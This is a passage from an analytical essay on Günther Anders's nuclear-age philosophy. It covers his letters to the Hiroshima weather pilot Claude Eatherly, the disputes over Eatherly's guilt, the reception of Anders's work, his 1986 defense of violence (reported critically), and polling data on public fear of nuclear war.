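Dupuy is more convincing when he argues that a disaster people have averted goes on seeming impossible, and their efforts look like a waste. He quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought it "the height of injustice" to deride alarmists because things did not turn out so badly, when having been wrong may have been their merit. This is fair, but a false prophet could also claim credit when nothing happens and vindication when something does, so no outcome would count against him.

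The outcome alone cannot settle the matter, but other evidence can. One first needs to know whether anyone acted differently because of the warning. If nobody did and the disaster still did not happen, the warning did not avert it, and either the danger was smaller than it seemed or people were lucky. Often one can also check the mechanism before any disaster happens. Researchers could test Pauling's claim this way by measuring strontium-90 in bones before anyone fell ill. The best evidence is a comparison. If a road jams on mornings without a traffic report and stays clear on mornings with one, the reports are preventing jams.

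Predictions of extinction cannot be checked against other cases, because there is only one mankind, and nobody would be left to confirm a correct one. They can be judged only by the mechanism, the near misses, and the time that has passed. In *Apocalypse without Kingdom* (2019), the English translation of an older essay, Anders disputes the claim that mankind has already passed the test by living with the bomb for years. He insists that nobody should mistake "not yet" for "never", and compares the situation to that of the early Christians, who had to keep expecting the end of the world although it did not come. Unlike the bomb, he thinks, the threat they faced was imaginary.

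Anders is right that the years without nuclear war are weaker evidence of safety than people think, but they are still some evidence. If the risk of nuclear war had been 10 percent every year since 1945, the chance of getting this far without one would have been about one in 5,000. At 1 percent a year, it would have been about 44 percent. The absence of nuclear war is therefore strong evidence against the higher figure and only slight evidence against the lower one. Anders gives neither a probability nor a date in the commandments or the theses, which protects him from refutation but also makes it hard to say how well he judged the danger.

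### Jonas and the worse prognosis

Jonas offered a rule for making decisions when the outcome is unknown. He and Anders had met in Husserl's seminar in Freiburg in the 1920s and stayed friends for life. Grelz reports that before publishing his *Philosophical Essays* in 1974, Jonas wrote to Anders to apologize for coming too close to his arguments. Anders answered warmly that he felt a son's pride in Jonas, not a father's.

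In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which appeared in German in 1979, Jonas argues that technology's consequences are so large that people have a duty to foresee them, but so complex that they cannot. He proposes a "heuristics of fear" in response. People often discover what they value only when they imagine losing it, so they should deliberately picture the worst that a technology could do. If forecasts conflict and the survival of mankind is at stake, they should give more weight to the worse one, because people may gamble with their own interests but never with the existence of mankind as a whole.

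Anders wanted a feeling strong enough to hold people back. For Jonas, fear is mainly a way of finding out what is at stake, and even a calm official could apply the rule that follows from it. The rule deliberately accepts false alarms, because people who ignore a true warning of extinction lose everything, while those who heed a false one lose only what they gave up.

But the prognosis is often terrible on both sides. The philosopher Karl Jaspers argued that totalitarianism could not be kept in check without the threat of total annihilation, and someone who dreads a totalitarian world above all could use Jonas's rule to justify keeping the bomb. One of Anders's replies to Jaspers, in the theses, is that political conditions change, whereas a nuclear war would rule out any further change. This suggests repairing Jonas's rule by giving the extra weight to the outcome that nobody can reverse,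 even if people fear another outcome more. The repaired rule settles the case against the bomb only if giving it up does not itself make nuclear war more likely, and it does not help when both paths could end in something irreversible.

### A state of mind instead of a policy

A government could not sign the commandments as a treaty, because Anders doesn't propose who should disarm first or how anyone would check. He mentions ending nuclear tests, ending weapons production and destroying stockpiles, but mainly to say that these steps are not enough. His advice to sabotage tactical discussions makes the problem worse, because diplomats cannot agree on a test ban or a limit on the number of weapons without discussing such details.

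Delegates raised related doubts in 1958, when Anders presented parts of the text at a conference against nuclear weapons in Japan. According to his diary, which Costello summarizes, they asked whether he expected the nuclear powers to comply immediately. Naturally not, he said, but when political and military leaders next defended their actions in moral terms, they would face "a changed moral climate". When the delegates asked what authority could make his rules binding, he replied that during a fire it does not do to question the legitimacy of the fire department. To his surprise, this won him their first real sympathy. (The diary is not a transcript. Anders admitted that he had rewritten almost every sentence, and Costello suspects that his opponents were kinder on the page than in person.)

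The line about the fire department is a good one but a weak argument, since it persuades only people who already agree that there is a fire. The reply about the moral climate is more serious, because leaders do have to justify themselves, and what they can get away with depends partly on what their listeners find monstrous. It would take experiments to show whether frightened listeners then do anything, and Anders had none. Even if they do, somebody still has to turn the new climate into particular demands.

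Anders later came closer to doing this with his proposal for a "product strike", in which workers and scientists would promise to check whether a job contributes, directly or indirectly, to mass destruction, to refuse or give up any that does, and to explain this to others. The Brooklyn Rail cites the precedent of German workers who refused to produce armaments in 1917 and 1918. The proposal turns the rule about the maxims of things into something a person can do at work. But as Dries and Walker note, Anders thought a strike by individuals would be pointless, and he said he was setting out a problem and had no solution to offer.

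The commandments address individuals. According to Aphelis, Anders's wife, Charlotte Zelka, translated them into English in 1959 so that he could send them to Claude Eatherly.

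## The letters to the Hiroshima pilot Claude Eatherly

On the morning of 6 August 1945, Claude Eatherly flew a weather plane, the Straight Flush, ahead of the Enola Gay and reported that the sky over Hiroshima was clear enough for bombing. Paul Tibbets, the pilot of the Enola Gay, then kept Hiroshima as his target, and his crew dropped the bomb at 8:15. *80 years after Hiroshima, the legacy of a Texas pilot lives on* (Suri, 2025) cites an estimate from Anne Harrington, a scholar of international relations at Cardiff University, that about 90 people took part in the two atomic bombings of Japan.

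Eatherly had some idea of what he was helping to do. *Defending the Indefensible* (Kuznick, 2008), an essay on Tibbets and the other airmen, describes a briefing for the crews of all seven planes two days before the bombing. They heard that the bomb would probably destroy almost everything within about three miles, though hardly any of them knew for certain that it was atomic.

Eatherly left the Air Force in 1947 and worked in sales for an oil company in Houston. In 1950 he tried to kill himself. For most of the next decade he moved between psychiatric wards and courtrooms, usually because he had passed a bad check, broken in somewhere or held up a shop. Anders read a short article about him in Newsweek and wrote to him on 3 June 1959, when Eatherly was a patient at the veterans' hospital in Waco, Texas. Their letters became the book *Burning Conscience*.

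### The argument of the first letter

Anders begins with what he elsewhere called mediality, in which people who act "like screws in a machine" may help to do things they would reject if they could imagine the effects. He calls such people guiltlessly guilty. Eatherly is one of the first, and Anders regards him as everyone's teacher because the same thing could happen to anybody tomorrow.

The phrase describes a familiar experience, though it sounds like a contradiction. A pharmacist who fills a prescription from a bottle the manufacturer mislabeled may poison a customer without having done anything wrong, but most people would still find it strange if she were untroubled. Anders adds that large organizations make such cases normal, and that the harm can now extend to an entire city.

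Eatherly fits this description only loosely, because he knew that a very destructive bomb was about to fall on a city. In a footnote to a later letter, Anders concedes that the crews had heard something about the test explosion in New Mexico, but he doubts that this knowledge was real to them. Eatherly would then be guiltless because he could not grasp the bomb's effect, even though he had heard about it. That excuse would cover nearly everyone involved, including President Truman, whom Anders did not want to excuse.

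The most original part of the letter is about repentance. Anders observes that people find it hard enough to come to terms with having harmed one person. Eatherly had, by Anders's count, 200,000 dead behind him, and nobody can feel pain or remorse on that scale, so his attempt to repent has to fail through no fault of his own. Anders tells him to keep trying and failing every day, because nothing else can take the place of repentance or keep people from doing such a thing again. Anders treats failed attempts at fear the same way in the commandments. He even finds Eatherly's failure consoling for others, though not for Eatherly, because if a man who once functioned as a screw can keep his conscience alert, other people can too.

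Anders contrasts Eatherly with two men who had stayed calm. Joe Stiborik, a radar operator on the Enola Gay, had said that for him the atomic bomb was just a bigger bomb. Truman, at 75, could think of nothing to regret except not marrying sooner.

Anders explains the forgeries and robberies in the same way. Eatherly felt guilty of something monstrous, but the public called him innocent or praised him as a hero. Since nobody would recognize his real guilt, he committed acts that everyone recognizes as crimes. This failed too, because the courts kept sending him back to the hospital as a sick man. Anders later supported this reading with Hegel's idea that a wrongdoer has a right to punishment.

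Anders's argument assumes that Hiroshima caused Eatherly's breakdown, but people forge checks and attempt suicide for many other reasons. According to Anders, the doctors had said that Hiroshima was not enough to explain their patient's behavior. Instead of answering them, he says that employees of a military hospital were hardly free to condemn the bombing, which may be true but has no bearing on whether they were right. No behavior could count against his argument, because he takes calm as a sign of suppression and collapse as a sign of moral health.

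### From the hospital to the White House

Eatherly replied within ten days and proposed a long correspondence. On 2 July Anders sent him the commandments, and Eatherly wrote back that he thought about them continually. Eatherly also asked whether nuclear scientists could be trusted to give up their "first love" and stop work on weapons. Anders thought some would and many would not. He therefore considered it more urgent to change public opinion until those who carried on felt surrounded by people who despised them.

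In his first letter Anders had also suggested that Eatherly send a message to Hiroshima for the anniversary of the bombing, and had drafted some of the words. Eatherly wrote to the city that summer and asked for forgiveness. Thirty young women injured by the bomb replied that they felt no enmity toward him and considered him a victim of war like themselves.

Most of the remaining letters concern Eatherly's attempts to get out of the hospital. His doctor promised to release him, then told him that Washington had refused. His brother would not sign for him. In January 1960 he had a letter smuggled out to say that he was in the ward for violent patients, and in May two doctors told a court that he still needed treatment. He escaped in October with the help of friends. Anders sent him numbered rules for life as a fugitive (mail every letter from a different place, never give a return address).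 Anders also sent the hospital a decoy letter so that the staff would think he knew nothing, and he hinted at a "vacation" in Mexico. The police caught Eatherly in December, and in January 1961 a court in Waco committed him again. Kuznick reports that four psychiatrists testified to schizophrenia and to delusions of leading a great peace movement, which they traced to guilt over Hiroshima.

On 13 January, a week before John F. Kennedy took office, Anders wrote him an open letter. Anders compared Eatherly's case to the Dreyfus affair, in which the French army had sent an innocent officer to a penal colony, and asked for psychiatrists from several countries to examine Eatherly again. He also invited Kennedy to sit down with Eatherly as a brother, because Kennedy would soon carry a similar burden as president.

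The letter contains his best-known use of the case. Adolf Eichmann was then in an Israeli prison awaiting trial, and Life magazine had just quoted his claim that he had been only "a little cog in the machinery". Anders, who had lost friends in the gas chambers, calls Eatherly the "great and hope-inspiring antipode" of Eichmann. Eichmann used the machinery as a pretext for giving up his conscience, while Eatherly recognized it as the danger to conscience. Anders draws the lesson that there is no such thing as merely "co-acting". Whatever people help to do, they do, and they must answer for it even if their own part was small. (He addressed the other half of the contrast three years later, in "We, Sons of Eichmann".)

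This seems to conflict with the first letter, in which Anders told Eatherly that a mere screw in a machine deserved no persecution. The two are consistent if Anders means that Eatherly was innocent when he acted but would have become guilty by treating his innocence as the end of the matter. Anders had dealt with blame the same way in his nuclear essays.

As a principle, this is a good answer to people who hide behind their orders. It works less well as a comparison of the two men. Eichmann had arranged deportations for years and knew where the trains went, so his defense that he was a cog was false. Eatherly had reported on the clouds over one city. He could also accept guilt without risking a conviction for Hiroshima, whereas Eichmann was facing the gallows.

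### Huie, Dugger and Elliott

In his letter to Kennedy, Anders also wrongly wrote that Eatherly had given the go-ahead on both atomic missions. Eatherly had no part in the Nagasaki raid. Anders had earlier told a Texas judge that Eatherly had seen a city vanish, but Eatherly flew back to base without seeing the explosion, according to Time's *Books*, a review of the first book to examine the legend.

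For *The Hiroshima Pilot* (1964), the journalist William Bradford Huie went through Air Force and hospital records and interviewed Eatherly's family and friends. He concluded that the story of the repentant pilot was false, that Eatherly was vain and dishonest, and that his troubles had little to do with Hiroshima. Ronnie Dugger, a Texas journalist who knew and liked Eatherly, replied in *Dark Star* (1967). Dugger accepted that Eatherly had been mentally ill and that vanity was part of his peace work, but thought his guilt and concern were genuine.

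George P. Elliott reviewed *Burning Conscience* and the later books by Huie and Dugger in Commentary's *The Eatherly Case*. He agreed with Anders about the bomb, and wrote that elsewhere Anders had stated some of the worst dilemmas of modern life. But he found that Anders had relied on magazine stories and Eatherly's own unreliable letters to turn him into "the archetypal martyr of our age". Anders had not met Eatherly when the publicity was at its height. Huie had paid $500 for letters that gave him access to the service records, but in Elliott's view he made "a case for the prosecution" and left out facts that helped Eatherly. Elliott thought Dugger came closest to the man but excused him too easily by suggesting that everybody is more or less in the same condition.

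Elliott is a little unfair when he says that nobody on Anders's side tried to find out the facts. Anders wrote to Eatherly's brother in November 1959 and to Eatherly's doctor two months later. He told the doctor that his picture of Eatherly might be incomplete or even distorted, since Eatherly had perhaps written only in his best moments, and he asked for corrections. Neither man replied, which should have left Anders as unsure as before, but a year later he assured Kennedy that the letters gave a complete portrait of Eatherly.

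### What the evidence supports

The dispute about Eatherly's motive depends partly on when he began to express guilt, and he was doing so well before Anders first wrote to him. Kuznick, citing Dugger, writes that doctors gave him shock treatment in 1954, when he was already expressing guilt about Hiroshima. At his trial in April 1957 for breaking into two Texas post offices, a psychiatrist testified that Eatherly felt responsible for 100,000 deaths. Two months before Anders's first letter, he told a reporter at the Dallas jail, "I do feel I killed those people." However, a month before the 1957 trial, a Dallas newspaper reported that he did not blame the war for his problems.

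In August 1960 Eatherly wrote to a member of the Japanese parliament that on the flight home from Hiroshima he had dedicated his life to abolishing nuclear weapons. The evidence from the 1940s is very hard to reconcile with that vow, though it doesn't rule out guilt that grew later. According to Time, he tried out for the next atomic tests, at Bikini in the Pacific in 1946, and applied for a permanent commission in the Air Force. His crewmates remembered him being annoyed that the Enola Gay's crew got all the glory. He then joined a scheme to invade Cuba and make it an American state, which ended when federal agents found the weapons.

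Other parts of that letter are doubtful too. Eatherly claimed he had expected clouds to hide the city and save it, while the bomb fell on a military headquarters near a bridge. He blamed the city's destruction on a miss of some 3,000 feet. But Kuznick puts the miss at only a few hundred feet, and the bridge was in the middle of the city. A man might well invent such a story out of guilt, to make the memory bearable, or out of vanity.

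Eatherly's relatives disagreed about his nightmares. His wife told Huie that he had slept soundly. His brother James, speaking after the funeral, remembered him waking night after night and saying that he could feel people burning. They may have been describing different years. Eatherly had not seen the city burn, so the burning children in his dreams were not memories.

Anders's theory that Eatherly committed his crimes to be punished has some support. Eatherly described walking into a store with a gun, telling the cashier to put the money in a sack, and leaving without it. Elliott mentions holdups in which Eatherly used an obvious toy pistol and accepted the answer that there was no money. People who mainly want cash don't behave like this. Huie suggested that Eatherly had learned that strange crimes brought him attention and no prison sentence, but Elliott thought Dugger had largely refuted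 that. Eatherly did behave self-destructively, but either Hiroshima or mental illness unrelated to it could explain this.

Eatherly gave differing explanations for his crimes. In April 1960 he wrote to a lawyer that he had been confused and looking for punishment, which was also Anders's reading. In an earlier letter he said he had wanted to shatter his image as a hero. Then in July 1960 he gave Anders another explanation of his conduct over the previous 14 years and asked him never to use it. Anders cut the passage and kept the secret, but added a footnote that this "surprising interpretation", if correct, would make it impossible to call Eatherly insane. Anders was right to respect the request, but readers of *Burning Conscience* get his theory of the crimes in full and learn of Eatherly's other explanation only through that footnote.

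Eatherly's mental illness is less doubtful, although Bertrand Russell declared in the preface that no unbiased reader of the letters could question his sanity. Huie and Dugger, who agreed on very little, both accepted that he had been out of his mind at times, and Commentary reports that he thought so himself. In January 1957 the Veterans Administration rated him 100 percent disabled by a mental condition connected with his service, but that does not show that Hiroshima was the cause. He had also flown into a radioactive cloud during the Bikini tests, and his brother Joe recalled him describing it as the most horrible moment of his life. The year after the tests, his wife miscarried an abnormal fetus, and he feared that radiation had damaged his sperm.

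A man with schizophrenia can still have good reason to feel guilty about what he did, so Anders was right to object to the doctors' vocabulary on this point. Even Eatherly's delusion that he led a peace movement had some basis. By 1961 he was receiving letters from peace groups and politicians in Japan, partly because of Anders's publicity.

The claim that the Air Force had Eatherly locked up to silence him rests almost entirely on his own word. He wrote that his brother had admitted to political pressure, and that his doctor had told him the hospital took orders from the Air Force and the State Department. Time counts the story of Air Force pressure among his embellishments, and Dugger thought officials had on the whole treated him decently. Robert Jungk, a journalist who wrote the foreword to *Burning Conscience*, says that the court of 1961 consisted only of psychiatrists chosen by the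 military, but in the same book Anders describes the jurors' discomfort at that hearing. The Air Force may well have disliked the publicity, but the doctors had an ordinary reason to keep a patient who had tried to kill himself and went into shops with a gun, so the conspiracy is unproven.

The term "Hiroshima pilot" misled people from the beginning, since most took it to mean the man who dropped the bomb. Elliott thinks Anders knew better and used it because he was impatient to reach the moral questions. Eatherly was sometimes careful, as when he told the people of Hiroshima that he was the major who had given the "go ahead", but at other times he said he had led the mission. The confusion harmed Tibbets. *Onboard the Enola Gay*, Air & Space's interview with the military writer Robert Harder, describes how Tibbets had to answer questions for the rest of his life about a false story that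 he had gone insane. Harder is hostile to Eatherly and sympathetic to Tibbets, but Kuznick, who is critical of Tibbets, reports the same rumors.

Eatherly's own words support Huie's portrayal of him as vain. Huie quotes him boasting that in a hundred years he would be the only American, except perhaps Truman, whom anyone connected with Hiroshima. Anders had already published a milder version in the July 1960 letter, where Eatherly remarks that his name has "far outgrown" those of the men who dropped the bomb. Eatherly adds that this should be used to show people what the bomb does, which is roughly the mixture of vanity and concern that Dugger found.

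Harrington takes a more generous view. She told Suri that Eatherly felt profound guilt, could not stand being called a hero, and was the only participant who struggled for long with what it meant to have been so close to such destruction. She also credits him with the only formal apology to the Japanese, and acknowledges the old debate about whether he was a malingerer. Her account fits the evidence about his later life reasonably well, although Anders suggested the apology. It is a poor description of the ambitious officer he was in 1946.

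### Evidence or illustration

Eatherly's guilt was on record by 1957 at the latest, before Anders first wrote to him, but Anders gave him a way to describe it. Eatherly said he could never have phrased the message to Hiroshima alone. In 1960 he asked whether he could present Anders's commandments as his own philosophy in a magazine article, without naming Anders, because he thought readers would otherwise doubt his sincerity. Anders advised him to quote them openly or rewrite them beyond recognition. Psychiatrists and reporters had influenced Eatherly's story before Anders did, so the letters of 1959 to 1961 are poor evidence of what Eatherly felt before anyone had explained it to him.

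Anders's theory of apocalypse blindness doesn't depend on Eatherly, because Anders had worked it out by 1956, three years before he heard of him. The bomber pilot who worried about the payments on his refrigerator also illustrates it better than Eatherly does. Anders loses Eatherly as an illustration of guiltless guilt, but that idea still stands, because whether people share responsibility for what they unknowingly helped to do is a moral question that one man's sincerity can't settle.

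Anders also used Eatherly as proof that apocalypse blindness can be overcome. In his first letter he says that Eatherly, by keeping his conscience alert, has proven that it can be done. Eatherly is weak evidence for this, because nobody can separate his conscience from his illness, his wish for attention and Anders's advice. It would not matter much if Anders had taught him some of the feeling. Anders's commandments assume that people can learn to feel more, so a successful pupil would count in their favor. But we can't tell from the letters whether Eatherly had learned to feel more or had only learned what to write.

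Anders seems to have wanted a repentant pilot before he found Eatherly. His 1956 essay already mentioned a troubled pilot, the one who fled to a monastery. In his foreword, Jungk dismisses as a myth the report that one of the Hiroshima pilots had entered a monastery, and says the officer had gone to manage a chocolate factory. If this is the same story, as seems likely, the first repentant pilot never existed. Jungk still calls the rumor "more true than reality", on the grounds that somebody was bound to repent sooner or later.

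The other airmen are better evidence, because Anders did not coach them and most of them defended the bombing. Robert Lewis, the copilot of the Enola Gay, appeared on American television in 1955 with a minister from Hiroshima and seemed to fight back tears. Lewis believed that the bomb had saved lives, but said he could not stop thinking about the women, children and old people. Kermit Beahan, who released the bomb on Nagasaki, insisted that he felt no guilt, and kept bags of letters from grateful veterans to calm any that might surface. Charles Sweeney, his pilot, said that whenever he came close to feeling guilty, he thought about Japanese atrocities and his dead classmates. He quietly gave his speaking fees to an orphanage in Hiroshima.

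None of these men claimed to feel the full number of deaths, so they do not refute Anders's claim that feeling has a limit. But they were less blind than he supposed. Lewis was troubled for decades without breaking down, and Beahan and Sweeney had to make an effort not to be troubled. Anders writes in the first letter that people usually deal with an enormous deed by suppressing it. That describes Beahan and Sweeney much better than his stronger claim that such a deed is too large to arouse any feeling.

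## How Anders's nuclear warnings were received

Dries (2019) writes in *Günther Anders und die 68er-Bewegung* that the Eatherly letters made Anders better known, but that West German opponents of the bomb had discovered him earlier. In 1957 Adenauer's government wanted to equip the new army with nuclear weapons under American control. About one and a half million West Germans protested over several months in the campaign against atomic death, which the Social Democrats led at first. In April 1958 Anders wrote to his former wife, Hannah Arendt, that he had become a "so-called nuclear moral expert" from whom people wanted only exclamation points.

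In February 1959 a students' committee against nuclear armament brought Anders to West Berlin, where he held a seminar and lectured on responsibility at the Free University. His main point, which Pollmann quotes, was that people who refuse to take part in murder keep their hands clean but do not abolish murder. Wolfgang Fritz Haug, then a student, later counted the seminar and Anders's 1956 book among the founding moments of Das Argument, which became a major journal of the Marxist left. Anders was probably its most frequent author in its early years.

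Pollmann thinks Anders's argument became simpler when he presented it to students in Berlin. The death camps had been central to the book, but he mentioned the murder of the Jews to them only in passing. Less than a year earlier, a court in Ulm had given reduced sentences to men who had murdered more than 5,000 Jews, because it accepted that responsibility had been fragmented. Anders did not mention the case, although it was a very good example of what he meant by mediality.

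Anders's political influence was also limited. The Social Democrats accepted nuclear deterrence in 1959 and dropped the campaign. It continued outside parliament, and from 1960 it mainly took the form of the Easter marches. Anders tried to start a branch in Vienna but failed.

### Objections to Anders and his argument

Some of the harshest criticism came from Anders's friends and was about him personally. One wrote that he had developed a "nuclear idée fixe" and was missing out on life. Anders printed the remark in his Japanese diary and partly agreed with it. He admitted that the question of whether the world will continue has no depth, and spoke of the "banality of the apocalypse". This is a good answer, because a question without depth can still need to be answered before any other.

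Hans Jonas was crueler in a letter to Arendt that Costello quotes, calling a reunion with Anders "a gruesome disappointment" and describing him as a savior of humanity who could no longer see, let alone love, any human being. Arendt complained to Jonas that Anders cited his unpublished novel about Molussia as if it were the Bible. Yet Jonas later worried that he had come too close to Anders's arguments, so he evidently thought better of them than of Anders's manners.

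Anders invited the charge of spreading panic by telling his readers to frighten their neighbors. Officials made the same complaint about other people's warnings. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) describes a cabinet meeting in December 1959 at which the American civil defense director discussed *On the Beach*, a film in which fallout kills the last people on earth. He called it "very harmful" because it left audiences feeling hopeless. A more serious version of the complaint came from inside the disarmament movement. Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, criticized his colleagues in 1951 for trying to "frighten men into rationality". A frightened public may want more bombs rather than fewer. According to Costello, Boyer concluded in 1986 that the scientists' fear campaign of the 1940s had fed the anti-communist hysteria that followed.

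Critics who thought Anders politically naive could point to West Berlin. He considered the bomb equally bad in Western and Soviet hands. But when he spoke there in 1959, the Soviet Union was trying to absorb the city into East Germany, and President Eisenhower soon declared that he would accept even nuclear war to prevent it. Anders's audience had a practical reason to ask what would protect them if the West gave up the bomb, and he did not answer that question in his theses.

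The dispute about expertise put Anders in an awkward position. Adenauer had told even physicists that they weren't competent to judge nuclear policy, and a philosopher who admitted that he knew little science had even less standing. Costello shows that Anders responded by seeking out prestigious scientists as correspondents. He needed their authority only for the facts, so relying on them was less inconsistent than it sounds with his argument that nobody needed authority to speak.

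### Jaspers on extinction and total rule

Karl Jaspers published a rival account in 1958, *Die Atombombe und die Zukunft des Menschen* ("The Atom Bomb and the Future of Mankind"). He agreed with Anders that the bomb could end human life and that treaties would not be enough unless people changed how they thought. But alongside extinction he saw a second danger in totalitarian rule, as Hitler and Stalin had practiced it, which could leave people alive but take away everything that made their lives worth living. He did not rule out that free people might have to risk human extinction rather than submit to such rule.

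Anders replied that nuclear war, unlike a political regime, is irreversible, and he made three other objections in his 1959 theses. First, the United States had used the bomb in 1945 when no totalitarian power was about to conquer it. Second, the argument dated from the years when only one side had the bomb, and had since become suicidal. Third, anyone who threatens everyone with annihilation is already exercising total rule, because the threat turns the earth into a concentration camp without an exit.

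The objection about 1945 shows that governments may use the bomb for other reasons, but not that they could do without it in 1958. The objection about monopoly is stronger, though a threat can deter an enemy who can make the same threat. The concentration camp is a bad comparison because West Berliners could vote, read opposition newspapers and travel. Pollmann observes that Anders himself weakened the analogy later in the same text.

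The remaining argument, from irreversibility, seems to me the crux. People under a dictatorship may outlive it or have grandchildren who do, as East Germans did in 1989. A defender of Jaspers can reply that deterrence contained the Soviet Union until then, and that the feared war never came. This may be true, but it describes a gamble that succeeded, and Anders asked whether anyone had the right to take it on behalf of people not yet born.

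### Neglect and a new readership

Jaspers received the Peace Prize of the German Book Trade in the year his book came out, while Anders had no university post and no comparable recognition. Anders's attempt to qualify as a professor around 1930 had failed, partly because of the political situation and partly because the philosopher Theodor Adorno objected to his work. Thirty years later Anders asked Adorno to speak at an Easter march. Adorno said that he didn't walk behind any flag, and when Anders answered "Then walk in front of it," he hung up.

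The students of 1968 did not make Anders their philosopher either, although he supported their protests against the Vietnam War. Dries explains that the 1956 book appeared too early for them and clashed with their hopes, because it made technology rather than rebellious youth the driving force of history. A chronicle of the movement about 2,000 pages long mentions him eight times. Anders exaggerated on purpose, quarreled with influential people and worked outside the universities. Any of these could explain the neglect, so it is not necessarily another case of apocalypse blindness.

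Anders found new readers in the early 1980s, when huge crowds protested NATO's plan to station new American missiles in Western Europe. Costello cites the historian Lawrence Wittner's view that these protests were perhaps the largest international citizens' movement of the century. In 1983 the city of Frankfurt gave Anders its Adorno Prize.

The anti-nuclear movement approved of Anders, but he was critical of its methods. When two young activists proposed a candlelight march in 1983, he replied that they were turning rebellion into a procession, and that their opponents would find the march just as picturesque as they did. He wanted people to block the roads to nuclear sites instead.

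### The defense of violence

In 1986, soon after the Chernobyl reactor accident, Anders went much further. In the magazine *natur*, and again in later texts, he argued that American missiles occupied West Germany, that radioactive waste meant nowhere was safe, and that mankind was therefore in a state of emergency, which permitted self-defense. Since he thought nonviolence no longer worked, he concluded that people may, and perhaps should, kill those who are prepared to kill mankind. He compared such resisters to the French Resistance and insisted that the aim of their violence was a state of nonviolence.

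Self-defense normally requires an attack that is about to happen and a response likely to stop it. Anders had an answer to the first requirement, because a nuclear attack leaves no time to respond once it begins, but he had no answer to the second. His argument had moved from sabotage to attacks on people partly because equipment is easy to replace. But by his own account of mediality, the people who run the apparatus are replaceable too. Killing an official would leave the missiles in place and would probably give the state a reason to suppress everyone else who opposed the missiles.

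Nonviolence had also achieved something. At Wyhl in southwestern Germany, local people and outside supporters used nonviolent disruption against a planned reactor, which was never built. At Brokdorf, where some protesters turned to militant tactics, farmers spread manure on their fields to keep them out, and the reactor went into operation. Costello notes that these outcomes were not clear at the time. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles, including those in West Germany. Historians disagree about how much the peace movement contributed, but Anders had been premature in ruling out peaceful means a year earlier.

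A volume of responses appeared in 1987. The harshest came from Horst Mahler, a founder of the terrorist Red Army Faction who later became a neo-Nazi. Mahler called Anders a desk murderer and compared him to Hitler and Himmler, but also wrote that the same appeal would have made Anders a prophet in 1970. Eckhard Wittulski, a scholar of Anders, called the general reaction "Pavlovian" because supporters and opponents alike fixed on the word "violence" and ignored the reasoning. Some of Anders's interpreters read the appeal as an exercise in seeing the violence built into the nuclear system. I find it hard to blame readers who took him literally, because Dries himself calls the appeal unmistakable, and in 1992, shortly before his death, Anders gave an interview titled "I take nothing back!"

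### Fear in the opinion polls

Anders wrote in 1956 that he had looked for fear and found hardly any. By then, American pollsters had been asking about the subject for ten years. The historian Boyer used their results to trace the rise and fall of public concern. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith 2003) compiles figures for the 1950s and 1960s. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske 1986) reviews more than 50 studies from 1945 onward.

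| Date | What Americans told pollsters | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean War, 1950–53 | They expected a world war within five years | up to 76% | Smith |
| 1955 and 1957 | Nuclear tests were a real danger | 17%, then 52% | Costello |
| 1959 | War was the nation's most urgent problem | 64% | Boyer |
| August 1959 | They expected a world war within five years | 19% | Smith |
| September 1961 | They expected a world war within five years | 53% | Smith |
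| April 1963 | They expected a world war within five years | 24% | Smith |
| 1965 | War was the nation's most urgent problem | 16% | Boyer |
| 1969 | Nuclear war was among the two or three main problems | 2% | Boyer |
| 1950s and 1983 | Their own chances of surviving a nuclear war were poor | about 40%, then about 70% | Fiske |

In polls from 1946 on, at least 63 percent of Americans believed that any major war would be nuclear. In 1959 most considered war the most urgent problem, but fewer than one in five expected a world war soon. People can take a danger seriously without thinking it likely, so a low expectation of war is not evidence of apocalypse blindness.

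The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the best test of whether people felt the danger, because war really was close. Interviewers questioned 547 people in two Illinois communities as the crisis ended. In the previous week, 65 percent had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout, compared with 28 percent in the spring. But only about one in nine had changed anything in their lives because of Cuba, and 4 percent had done anything for their safety. Accounts from universities suggest more fear, and a Michigan student recalled feeling "numb, afraid, and helpless". The two communities may not represent the whole United States, but the survey results suggest that people were neither panicking nor oblivious.

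Boyer's main finding is that concern came in cycles, rising from 1954 with the hydrogen bomb tests and collapsing after the 1963 treaty banned all but underground testing. He criticizes the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who attributed Americans' passivity to psychic numbing, a weakening of feeling that Lifton first observed in survivors of Hiroshima. Numbing that is always present cannot explain why people worried in 1961 and not in 1965. The same objection applies to Anders, since people's ability to imagine a catastrophe did not decline in those four years.

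Boyer prefers to explain the decline in public concern about nuclear weapons by the circumstances of the time. Treaties gave an impression of progress, and underground tests did not contaminate milk with fallout. Officials promoted peaceful atomic power, strategists promised that deterrence would be stable, and activists turned to opposing the Vietnam War. Meanwhile, the United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after the 1963 test ban treaty than in the five years before. Boyer concedes that some of the relief was reasonable, because relations with the Soviet Union had improved and war had become less likely.

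The historian Spencer Weart, in *Nuclear Fear* (1988), also found that people's fear did not simply depend on the danger. He traced images of atomic doom to stories about radium and mad scientists from decades before Hiroshima, and argued that people later transferred some of their anxiety about bombs to nuclear power stations. This gives Anders some support. A reactor accident can be terrible but cannot end mankind, so people whose fear matched the danger would not have shifted it from bombs to reactors.

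Fiske's review supports Anders more strongly. In local surveys from the early 1980s, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at about one in three on average, and people in Chicago at one in two. Most expected to die in it. Yet they seldom worried, and most did nothing beyond telling pollsters that they favored a freeze on both sides' weapons. When interviewers asked what they imagined, they described ruined buildings and general destruction much more than suffering people, whereas survivors of Hiroshima spoke almost entirely of human misery. This is close to Anders's claim that people knew the result but could not picture it.

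But Fiske explains the calm more simply. She compares the average citizen to a friend who has a one-in-three chance of dying of cancer, believes she can do nothing about it, and goes on with her life. Some people call the friend brave and others say she is in denial. It is not irrational to worry little if one is right that worrying will change nothing. Antinuclear activists had more concrete images of nuclear war, thought about it for several minutes a day, and believed that citizens could prevent it. This fits Anders's principle that what I cannot do does not concern me. But the activists' concern, like the physicists' alarm, counts against the idea that feeling has a fixed limit.

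Anders could reply that even at its height, this fear was far too small for the end of mankind, and perhaps it was. But if he treats any amount of fear as too little, no poll could be evidence against him. He would have to say how much fear is enough, or at least make a claim about how fear changes, such as that it does not grow with the number of people in danger. The polls can't settle this, because the size of the arsenals and the likelihood of war changed at the same time, but an experiment can vary one and hold the other constant.

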